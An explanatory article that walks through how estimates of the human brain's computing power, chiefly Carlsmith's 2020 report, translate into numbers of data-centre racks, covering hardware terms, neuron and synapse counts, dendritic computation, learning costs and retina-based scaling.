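# How Many Data-Centre Racks Match the Raw Computing Power of a Human Brain

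## The rack calculation and the terms it uses

Data centres are buildings that house computers in racks, which are metal cabinets roughly the height of a door. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate how much computing power is enough to do what a human brain does. A single division converts any such estimate into a number of racks. Most of the difficulty is in determining the four numbers used in the calculation, especially the one for the brain.

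Some early writers on artificial intelligence, notably Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, tried to predict when human-level machines would arrive by asking when available hardware would match the brain. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, returned to this question in 2020 because it wanted brain-based figures as inputs to a forecast of when people could afford to train various kinds of AI system. For that project Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the computing power needed.

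The formula is:

**racks = brain estimate / (rack power × efficiency × utilisation)**

The brain estimate is the number of operations per second that someone judges enough to do what a human brain does, or to run a stated kind of brain model. The denominator is the usable speed of one rack, found by multiplying rack power, efficiency and utilisation. Rack power is the electricity one rack draws, efficiency is the number of operations per second it gets from each watt, and utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that a real program achieves.

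### Operations, watts and racks

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. The number of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number per second, measures speed. *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training the language model GPT-4 and a speed of about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s for an iPhone 12. At that speed, the phone would need more than 60,000 years to do the same work.

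The number format, or precision, is the count of bits (binary digits) that a computer uses for each number. The usual formats are FP64, FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4, where the figure gives the number of bits. The standard is 32 bits, and 16 is called "half precision". Using fewer bits makes numbers coarser but allows more operations per watt, so a chip has a separate top speed for each format it supports. The rack calculation has to use a brain estimate and a hardware figure that refer to comparable operations. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for modelling what happens at a connection between two brain cells, so dividing his estimates by a machine's FP64 speed gives too many racks.

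A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's energy needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, or about 1.67 million joules. Divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is a little over 19 joules per second, or roughly 20 watts. Because a watt is one joule per second, an efficiency in FLOP/s per watt is the same quantity as one in FLOP per joule. A machine with an efficiency of 10^12 FLOP/s per watt does a trillion operations for each joule it consumes.

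IFP describes a rack as a cabinet that holds several dozen stacked computers, together with network switches, power supplies and backup batteries. Engineers measure its height in units of 1.75 inches. Common sizes are 42 and 48 units, or 73.5 and 84 inches of usable height. An ordinary server draws a few hundred watts, so a rack of thirty servers at 300 watts each would draw 9 kilowatts. That is about what IFP found typical in mid-2024, though racks built for AI draw far more.

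Rack power excludes the electricity a data centre uses for cooling and for converting its supply. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, the building's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. IFP gives an average of about 2.5 for large data centres in 2007 and a little over 1.5 in 2024, with Google and Meta near 1.1. The overhead raises the electricity bill but does not change the number of racks.

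The other mistake is to multiply an efficiency figure for the processor chips alone by the power drawn by the whole rack, including its memory, fans and switches. If the processors draw 7 of a rack's 10 kilowatts, this overstates the rack's speed by more than 40%.

The calculation includes utilisation because the maker's stated maximum, the peak FLOP/s, is the speed of the rack when every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. In practice the units often wait for data. A program that gets 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s out of a rack with a peak of 10^16 has a utilisation of 40%. If the efficiency figure was measured on a real program, it already includes the waiting time, so utilisation should be set to 100% to avoid counting the loss twice.

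Carlsmith's estimates deliberately exclude this problem. He assumes that the computer has enough memory, and fast enough links, to make full use of its FLOP/s, and he warns that readers therefore can't tell directly from his numbers which actual machines would be sufficient. Adjusting for utilisation partly corrects for this assumption, but not when a rack has too little memory to hold the model.

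### An invented example

Suppose the brain estimate is 10^18 FLOP/s, a rack draws 10 kilowatts, its efficiency is 10^12 FLOP/s per watt and its utilisation is 40%. These round numbers are only illustrative. Ten kilowatts is 10^4 watts, so the rack's peak is 10^4 × 10^12 = 10^16 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s of that is usable. Matching the brain estimate therefore takes 10^18 / (4 × 10^15) = 250 racks.

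Since the formula contains only multiplication and division, an error of a factor of ten in any input moves the answer by a factor of ten:

| Input | Value in the example | Racks if the true value is ten times smaller | Racks if it is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate | 10^18 FLOP/s | 25 | 2,500 |
| Rack power | 10 kW | 2,500 | 25 |
| Efficiency | 10^12 FLOP/s per watt | 2,500 | 25 |
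| Utilisation | 40% | 2,500 | impossible (100% gives 100 racks) |

Errors in the inputs can also compound. If the true brain figure is ten times higher than assumed and the true efficiency ten times lower, the answer is 25,000 racks instead of 250. Errors can just as easily cancel, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the inputs are right.

The brain estimate is less certain than the other inputs. An engineer can look up or measure rack power and peak speed, and utilisation can't exceed 100%. For the brain, Carlsmith finds a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible using one of his methods, which is equivalent to between 1/400 of the invented rack and 25 such racks.

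Multiplying the number of racks by rack power gives the total power they draw, and rack power cancels out of the result. In the example, packing the same chips ten times more densely, into 100-kilowatt racks, cuts the count to 25 but leaves the total at 2.5 megawatts. A falling number of racks may therefore reflect better chips or just tighter packing, but only better chips, or better use of them, reduce the total power.

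### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It has a main body, branching extensions called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long projection called the axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or nerve impulse, travels down the axon to its ends.

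At each end the axon nearly touches another cell, usually on a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse. The arriving spike can trigger the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross the gap and bind to receptors on the other side. The receptors then open channels that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers often summarise the size of this push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of both neurons, and neuroscientists regard these changes as a large part of learning. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most attempts to count the brain's operations use it as their unit.

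The standard figure for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review article, reports that 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, and that the brain also has 84 billion cells that aren't neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that the 86 billion figure is the average of only four male brains, so the true average probably lies between about 73 and 99 billion. A later study applied the same technique to the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range for the true average of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. Goriely considers age, sex, brain weight and undetected laboratory error but can't settle on any of them.

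The range of 61 to 99 billion neurons hardly matters for counting racks, because it spans a factor of 1.6, which would turn 250 racks into 400 at worst. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten. Textbook estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, for a total between 10^14 and 10^15. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

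The brain's power consumption is much better known. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, gives the usual figure of 20 watts and notes that the computer he was typing on needed 80. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. Other papers give similar power figures. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25 watts, and *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives about 15.

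It is less clear how much of the brain's 20 watts goes on anything like arithmetic. According to *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, computation in the cortex uses only about 0.1 watts, while sending signals over long distances uses 3.5. So the 20 watts, like the power of a rack, covers much besides the operations themselves, and comparing the brain with the processor chips alone would unfairly favour the chips.

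### What "equivalent to the brain" can mean

*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a FLOP/s figure for the brain but immediately adds that the analogy with digital computers "should not be taken literally". Carlsmith first thought such figures might have an agreed meaning, but came to think it much more likely that they refer to several different ideas and that people switch between them without noticing.

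His analogy is with bridges. Suppose you want to build a bridge over a river with a pile of bricks, and you know of only one bridge like the one you want. If that bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. If it is made of steel, you first have to work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel. And if somebody asks how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, there is no answer until they say what they want to know. The brain is like the steel bridge because it doesn't obviously perform FLOPs.

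One version of the question is how much computing is enough for **equal task performance**, where a task is a required relation between inputs and outputs. One of Carlsmith's examples is to read a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as the average referee's. The machine can use any method and doesn't have to be conscious. Carlsmith's main estimates are of how much computing would be enough in this sense. A rack count based on one of them therefore means that this many racks would be enough with the right software, which might be extremely hard to write. Fewer racks might also be enough. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers on the project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, those tasks couldn't be done with many fewer racks, but Carlsmith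 didn't investigate the claim.

Someone else might ask how much computing it takes to run **a brain-like model**, one that does the tasks in something like the brain's own way. Neuroscience bears more directly on this question, but the answer depends on whether the model needs a unit for every neuron, every membrane channel or every molecule. Carlsmith shows that the same difficulty arises with the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, playing the game Donkey Kong. The FLOP/s needed to play the game "the way the 6502 does it" depend on whether you imitate the chip's individual transistors, only its logic gates or only its larger components, and nothing about the chip singles out one of these as correct. Too much detail also gives silly results. The V100, a graphics chip, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, but simulating it transistor by transistor would take vastly more, and nobody would call the larger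 number the V100's computing power.

For forecasting, the most relevant question may be how much computing will be used by the systems people can find, for instance by training. Training means running a program on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until it does the task well. A system found this way could use much more computing than the best possible program, and it needn't resemble a brain. Carlsmith's favourite version of the question is how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems to do the tasks will use. It is also among the hardest to estimate, since it depends on what sort of training produces what sort of ability.

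He also considers looser analogies with computers, such as "the operations per second the brain performs", and finds that most of them reduce to one of these questions. Far more membrane channels open and close in the brain each second than spikes pass through synapses, so anyone counting operations has to explain why they chose one kind of operation over another.

All of these figures, and the rack formula itself, cover only running a system. Training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that classifies images. It needs about 10^10 FLOP per image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

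## Counting the brain's operations from its neurons and synapses

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method. He works out which of the brain's mechanisms a model would have to include to do what the brain does, then estimates how many operations per second it would take to run them. His answer is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which came to between 1/400 of a rack and 25 racks in the invented example.

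Simulating every molecule would take vastly more computation than that, so he needs a rule for what to leave out. He assumes that a process inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that turns incoming signals into the right outgoing ones can therefore ignore the rest of the cell's machinery. He separately estimates the computation needed for spikes arriving at synapses, for determining whether each neuron fires, for learning, and for any other kinds of signal.

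### Spikes arriving at synapses

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. So 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through synapses each second. Counting one FLOP per spike gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission.

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the experts he consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10. He uses a lower average, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003 Lennie calculated how many spikes the cortex's energy supply could support and got an average of 0.16 per neuron per second. When Lennie set every parameter to underestimate the energy a spike uses, the result rose only to 0.94. Lennie estimated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

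Direct recordings often show higher firing rates, but electrodes may favour the most active cells. One estimate for the visual cortex of cats is that more than 90% of neurons fire so rarely that recordings could miss them. Lennie's calculation covers only the cortex, which holds 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Some cells elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain), don't seem to fire so rarely. Carlsmith considers an average of 10 spikes per second possible, though Lennie's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten to a hundred. That average would raise the top of the range tenfold.

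Older estimates were mostly higher because they assumed faster firing. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 operations per second. Nick Bostrom's 1998 figure of about 10^17 came from 5 × 10^14 synapses, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. With 0.1 to 1 signals per second instead, his calculation gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15. Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2 × 10^16 assumed 200 calculations per second at each of 10^14 connections, and falls to between 10^13 and 10^14 at the same lower rates. The rough agreement among these estimates is weak support for any of them, because they all multiply synapses by a firing rate and would all be wrong if that is the wrong way to count.

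The argument for counting one FLOP per spike is that a computer can imitate a spike's immediate effect by adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one operation. Artificial neural networks usually multiply each input by a weight and add the result to a sum, which is two operations. But their inputs resemble firing rates, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so this comparison gives fewer than two FLOP per spike.

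The addition needn't be very precise, because synapses don't seem to store precise weights. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated a minimum of 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in a 2008 roadmap for copying whole brains in software, cited evidence for values from 0.25 to 5 bits. Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) suggested that some synapses have as few as two strengths, or one bit. Koch (1999) put the resolution of a neuron's voltage a little higher, at 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith's guess that 8-bit operations would be enough is based on these figures. If he is right, this part of the estimate should be compared with a rack's FP8 speed. FP4 would be too coarse for Bartol's synapses, since four bits can distinguish only 16 values.

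Counting each spike at a synapse as one addition leaves out some of what the synapse does. Synapses are unreliable, and at some of them a spike has less than a 10% chance of releasing any neurotransmitter. Simulating this probably takes little compute, because it needs only a random draw from a simple distribution, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways. The channels at a synapse also open and close over some milliseconds rather than instantly. Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP per spike for this time course and at least 10 more for learning. At roughly 50 FLOP per spike, 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and 5 spikes per second, his total is 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he means as a lower bound. Carlsmith's high-end estimate allows 100 FLOP per spike, to cover Sarpeshkar's figure and leave some margin.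 This brings the top of the range for synaptic transmission to 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Charging nothing for idle synapses

The estimate so far counts no operations for a synapse between spikes, which at these firing rates arrive one to ten seconds apart. Carlsmith calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not it has received a spike. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Multiplying this by the number of FLOP per update gives the total FLOP per second.

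In the invented example, a rack delivers 4 × 10^15 usable FLOP/s. Processing 10^15 spikes per second at one FLOP each would take a quarter of a rack. Updating 10^15 synapses every millisecond, also at one FLOP each, would take 250 racks.

The assumption is reasonable as long as a synapse's weight stays fixed between spikes, because then there is nothing to calculate. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) wrote a large cortical simulation that updated neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrived. Ordinary neural-network programs waste operations multiplying by zero, which Carlsmith regards as an engineering problem, not a fact about the brain. This waste still matters when counting racks. If the hardware can't skip idle synapses, the multiplications by zero count towards utilisation, which can look high even though almost all of the work is useless.

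### The cost of deciding when to fire

Firing decisions make up a significant part of the total operation count, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Most neuron models recalculate the cell's state at every time-step, a thousand times per second, whereas each synapse receives at most one spike per second. The more frequent updates make up for the smaller number of cells.

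Models of a neuron vary widely in complexity. The simplest is the ReLU, a unit used in many artificial neural networks, which outputs the sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model uses two equations and can reproduce behaviours such as a neuron's gradual slowing under constant input. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe the flow of different charged particles through the membrane's channels, and their single-compartment version treats the whole cell as having one voltage. At the complex end, Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) started from a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron with its full dendritic tree, and looked for an artificial network that could predict its output to the millisecond. The network they found has seven layers of 128 channels each.

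The table gives each model's computing requirement scaled up to 10^11 neurons, the round number Carlsmith uses. The last column gives the equivalent number of hypothetical racks.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per time-step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain | Racks in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 per 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 | 1/400 |
| Izhikevich | 13 per 1 ms | 1.3 × 10^4 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1/3 |
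| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 per 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 30 |
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | 1.8 × 10^7 per 1 ms | 1.8 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 450,000 |
| The detailed simulation itself | about 10^10 per 1 ms | about 10^13 | about 10^24 | 250 million |

The operation counts for the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models are Izhikevich's from 2004, and Carlsmith didn't verify them. The Hodgkin-Huxley count assumes that a computer can evaluate an exponential in ten operations. The seven-layer network's first layer takes in 1,278 synaptic inputs and needs about 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition. The other six layers need 3.4 million in total. Counting the multiplications and additions separately gives 1.8 × 10^7 FLOP per millisecond. Carlsmith's table shows 10^7, apparently because the table treats each pair as one operation,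 although he counts two in his text. The last row is little more than a guess. Carlsmith multiplied the seven-layer network's operation count by a thousand because its makers had found it about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitates.

The estimate depends as much on the time-step as on the neuron model. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then work out in one go when it would have fired. Sarpeshkar counts the 1,200 FLOP of a Hodgkin-Huxley calculation only when the neuron spikes. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, that would cut the table's 1.2 × 10^17 to between 1.2 × 10^13 and 1.2 × 10^14. But some networks of very simple neurons synchronise correctly in simulation only with steps of a thousandth of a millisecond, which would multiply the computation needed for a model with one-millisecond steps by a thousand.

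The simple versions of these models predict fairly well when real neurons fire. Gerstner and Naud (2009) describe one with a moving threshold that predicted 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the main type of cortical neuron) and 82% of the spikes of another type, when experimenters injected random currents into the cells. A perfect score isn't possible, because real cells don't respond identically from one trial to the next. But injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where most of the complications are, and nobody can yet record all the inputs a neuron receives in a living animal or reproduce them at will. It is also unclear how accurate a model's predictions have to be, because nobody knows what most neurons do.

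Carlsmith's range runs from 10^13 FLOP/s, if each neuron is modelled as a ReLU, to 10^17 FLOP/s, if each is a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model. He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary.

### How much the dendrites compute

The two rows of the table with the most operations are there because of dendrites, which Carlsmith names as probably the largest uncertainty about firing decisions. Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but they also affect how those signals combine. Inputs that arrive together on the same branch can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. One reason is the NMDA receptor, which controls a channel that opens properly only if the surrounding membrane is already excited. Dendrites also produce their own spikes, and in one set of measurements in living animals, there were five to ten times as many spikes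 in the dendrites as in the cell body.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason why imitating this might still take little computation. A dendrite is a tree, so each branch works only on its own inputs, and there can't be more branches than inputs. Without dendrites, a neuron with 1,000 inputs would need 1,010 FLOP per update, counting one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linear step (one where the output isn't proportional to the input). Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, raises this to 1,120. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

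The argument is weaker than it looks, because it counts operations for every input at every time-step. Under the sparse assumption, 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second require about one FLOP per millisecond in total. Updating a hundred branches every millisecond requires about 1,100 FLOPs per millisecond. For 10^11 neurons that is roughly 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, and a thousand branches per neuron would exceed it. Many published models of dendrites use far fewer branches.

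Beniaguev's network is the main evidence for a much larger figure. When his group removed the NMDA receptors' effect from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer could predict it, so these receptors seem to account for most of the difficulty. Carlsmith gives the result limited weight. The group thought a smaller network could probably do the same job, and predicting every spike to the millisecond may be more than the brain's tasks require. He also points out that a system doesn't necessarily have the computing power needed to predict it, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to forecast it.

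Beniaguev's group proposed settling the matter by teaching a real cortical neuron to do something that only a large network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that it would work. In June 2026 Ido Aizenbud, Beniaguev and others took a step in this direction with *What can a neuron compute* (2026). According to the abstract, part of which the blog New Savanna (2026) reprinted, they developed a training method called TwinProp that works through a digital twin, a computer model of the neuron. They conclude that single pyramidal neurons are "general-purpose analog computational units". Harder tasks used more of the dendrites' non-linear mechanisms, and performance fell markedly when the researchers removed those mechanisms or collapsed the dendrites. They offer predictions to test in living animals, but until somebody tests them, the work mostly shows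 what a neuron with the right weights could do, and a brain might not use its neurons that way. According to Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a 2026 paper in *PNAS* by members of the same group reports that the shape of the dendrites and the non-linear behaviour of the synapses make human cortical neurons functionally more complex.

Evidence that dendrites process information on their own is starting to come from living animals. In August 2026 Scientific American reported on recordings in which dendrites sometimes kept a trace of past activity or became active before the cell body. Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, compared a single neuron to a whole neural network. The recordings make a neuron model with no dendrites harder to defend, but a model with a few branches per neuron might still capture this behaviour.

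Another result favours simple models. Lynn (2026), in *Simple Input–Output Dependencies Explain Neuronal Activity*, used a logistic model to predict each neuron's activity from that of other recorded neurons. The model has the form of a single artificial neuron, adding up weighted inputs and turning the sum into a probability of firing. It accounted for more than 90% of the uncertainty about a neuron's output in mice, and for 62% in the worm *C. elegans*, according to Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*. For the median neuron, five well-chosen inputs were enough.

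Dehghani argues that success of this kind doesn't show that the neuron itself is simple. His toy neuron has two branches with three inputs each, and a branch contributes only if all three of its inputs are active. The probability of firing is 6% with neither branch active, 46% with one and 86% with both. Given all six inputs, a model that just adds up their separate effects captures 55% of the information they carry about the output. Given only a summary of each branch, the additive model captures 81% of the information that remains, and given a single variable for the whole cell body, it captures 99%. The neuron follows the same rule in all three cases, but the summaries discard information that the additive model couldn't capture.

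Lynn's 90% is a share of all the uncertainty about the output, not just of what a coarse view leaves, so it reflects predictive success. Whether it helps with counting operations is less clear. The connections in his model are statistical relations between cells recorded at the same moment and needn't be synapses. A neuron's neighbours may predict it well because they receive the same inputs. To replace the neuron in a working model, you have to calculate its output from its own inputs, which could be much harder.

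### Learning and other signals

A brain model that can't learn won't do everything a brain does, so Carlsmith has to count the computation needed to model changes in synapses and neurons. Some of these changes are slow enough to need little computation. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small protrusions where many synapses form, appear or disappear over two weeks. Synaptic weights can change much faster, and researchers don't agree on what determines these changes.

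Carlsmith therefore looks at how much computation various learning rules would need. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Benna and Fusi (2016) give each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning doesn't wipe out old. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this multiplies the computation by 2 to 30. More elaborate versions of gradient descent would need far more, but he found nobody who argues that the brain uses them.

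Energy use gives a rough check on how much computation learning adds. Lennie estimated that 54% of the energy in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, goes on ordinary signalling: 28% on maintaining the neurons' resting voltage, 13% on spikes and 13% on restoring the balance of charged particles afterwards. The remaining 46% covers learning and everything else the tissue does. If computation were proportional to energy use, learning would less than double the total. That assumption is doubtful, because a chemical process that uses little energy can take a lot of computation to simulate.

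Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP for learning per spike through a synapse, which again comes to at most 10^17 FLOP/s. This limit depends on applying the multipliers to a low starting point. Multiplying his high-end estimate for synaptic transmission by 30 would give 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, thinks the brain may adjust its membrane channels as well as its synapses, and there are considerably more channels than synapses. The sparse assumption may also fail for learning if a synapse has hidden variables that keep changing between spikes.

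Recent work on dendrites could raise or lower the learning budget. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Petrovici, 2026) reviews models in which a neuron's separate compartments give each synapse the error signal it needs for gradient descent, using only local information. These models make it more likely that the brain uses something like gradient descent, which adds only a factor of two. They also imply that a model of learning would have to include the compartments, even if a model of firing alone could omit them.

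The brain has several other ways of sending signals, and some of them clearly affect behaviour. What matters for the estimate is whether they would add much to a budget that already allows 10^17, and Carlsmith thinks not, because most of them are slow, rare or imprecise:

- **Neuropeptides and other diffusing chemicals** can change how whole circuits behave, but many act on groups of cells at once. At some nerve endings it takes around 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide.
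- **Glia**, the main cells in the brain other than neurons, are about as numerous as neurons, so at the same cost per cell they would at most double the total. A non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.
- **Electric fields** from active neurons shift their neighbours' voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs about 15 millivolts to reach its firing threshold.
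- **Electrical synapses**, where current passes directly from cell to cell, are fast and precise. A model may have to update them every millisecond, in which case they would need to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to stay cheap.

His case is weakest for electrical synapses, and he admits that he leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to consider them minor.

The upper estimates for synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning add up to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10^17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to be meaningful. He also says he didn't reach the three ranges independently. He started with one FLOP per spike and found that multiplying by 10 to 100 would cover most of the complications he knew about.

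### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists levels of detail at which one might copy a brain and estimates the computing power each would need, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels that participants in a 2007 workshop found most plausible. A network of spiking neurons needs 10^18 FLOP/s, or 250 of the hypothetical racks. Electrophysiology, which adds the detailed electrical behaviour of the cells, needs 10^22, or 2.5 million racks. The metabolome, which adds the concentrations of the small molecules involved in the cells' chemistry, needs 10^25, or 2.5 billion racks.

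Carlsmith noticed that Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 doesn't fit the method used in the rest of their chart, which would give 10^19 (10^15 synapses at 10 FLOP each, with 1,000 time-steps per second). This factor of ten matters less than the gap between both figures and Carlsmith's own, much lower estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom's network is not much more detailed than a model that adds a weight whenever a spike arrives, but they count operations for every synapse at every time-step. Counting operations only for spikes, with the same 10^15 synapses and 10 FLOP, gives 10^15 to 10^16. Their lowest plausible level therefore differs from Carlsmith's range mainly because it includes idle synapses, while their higher levels reflect a disagreement about biology.

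He cautions that the people who came to a workshop on copying brains were not a random sample. But several of the experts he interviewed also expect to need more detail than he allows for. De Schutter argues that evolution works by adding complexity, and that the complexity is there for good reasons. Eric Jonas said that active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times more computing than simple addition of inputs. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate *C. elegans*, considers very simple neuron models unlikely to be enough and would plan for the worst case until somebody shows that a simplification works. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet he said that no model captured even half of its behaviour.

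Others reply that biological detail can be real without mattering to the computation. Zador told Carlsmith that he expects something like an integrate-and-fire model, which is even simpler than Izhikevich's, to be adequate. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, accept that the brain's biology shapes its algorithms but argue that "surprisingly few details matter". When they add constraints such as limited energy and non-negative firing rates to otherwise simple networks, the networks predict what individual neurons respond to. Carlsmith doesn't think a shortage of FLOP/s is the main obstacle to simulating the worm, so the failure to simulate it is poor evidence for a high figure. More generally, he argues that being unable to rule out a high requirement doesn't make it the best guess.

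Overall, he finds the reasons to go below his range more convincing than the reasons to go above it. Groups of thousands of neurons often behave as if they had only about ten independent variables, perhaps because single neurons are too noisy to rely on, and a computer might not need the redundant neurons. He also estimates that modelling the V100 chip transistor by transistor, with 2 × 10^10 transistors, 10^9 ticks per second and one FLOP per transistor per tick, would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times what the chip can actually do. Someone who counts the brain's parts without knowing how it works could overshoot in the same way, though they could also undershoot if the parts they chose to model were not enough to do the job.

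## Estimates from function, energy and communication

Carlsmith also looks at methods that don't start by counting the brain's parts. One is to find out how much computing a machine needs to do the same job as some part of the brain, then scale up to the whole brain. Another is to estimate how much computation the brain's energy supply could support. A third is to compare how fast brains and computers move information, and infer from that how they compare at arithmetic.

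### Scaling up from the retina

In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye and one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. About a million ganglion cells carry the retina's output down the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each cell reports edges and movement in its own patch of the scene, and in his experience with robot vision a computer needs about 100 calculations to detect either. He allowed ten detections per second, roughly the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate frames apart. This puts the retina at about 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second. By his figures the brain is 75,000 times heavier than the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and multiplied to get 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

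Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, expected the robot-vision figures to be accurate. But besides finding edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to different light levels, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements.

The scaling factor is less certain still. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar's figure is 0.4 grams, which lowers the factor to about 4,000. Scaling by energy use also gives about 4,000. Scaling by neurons gives 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by synapses gives 100,000 to a million. With these factors, Moravec's estimate ranges from 10^12 to 10^15.

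Estimates scaled up from the retina all assume that a gram, neuron or synapse elsewhere in the brain does about as much computing as one in the retina. The retina probably changes less with experience, has fewer connections, and passes signals mostly in one direction, so it may take unusually little computation to imitate. Moravec argued instead that because vision is so important, evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina specialists were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

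More recent models of the retina give much higher figures. They are neural networks trained to predict the ganglion cells' actual spikes, which is harder than finding edges. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina itself. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of activity, almost all of it to process the image, so predicting extra cells adds little. This works out to 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell if ten cells share the network, but only about 10^7 if 2,500 do. Carlsmith uses 10^7, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina's million ganglion cells, but he says he has no clear idea how many cells to assume. Assuming ten would raise the estimate about 200 times.

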